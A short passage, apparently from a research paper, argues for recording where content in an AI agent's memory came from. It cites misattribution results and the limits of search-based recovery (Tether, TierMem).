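Even without an attacker, there is still a strong case for recording where content came from when it first appears. Models recognized their own words perfectly when asked immediately but misattributed most of them later. Tether recorded nearly all dependencies when they were in view but missed up to a third when they arrived in separate sessions.

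If the trail is lost, the agent may still be able to search the original history or rebuild its notes from it. Searching works reasonably well for finding a missing detail, as TierMem's results without links show. It is less suited to finding everything affected by an error, because the affected notes may not mention the source. A search for the invalid key onyx would not return the note recording that grouse had passed its check.
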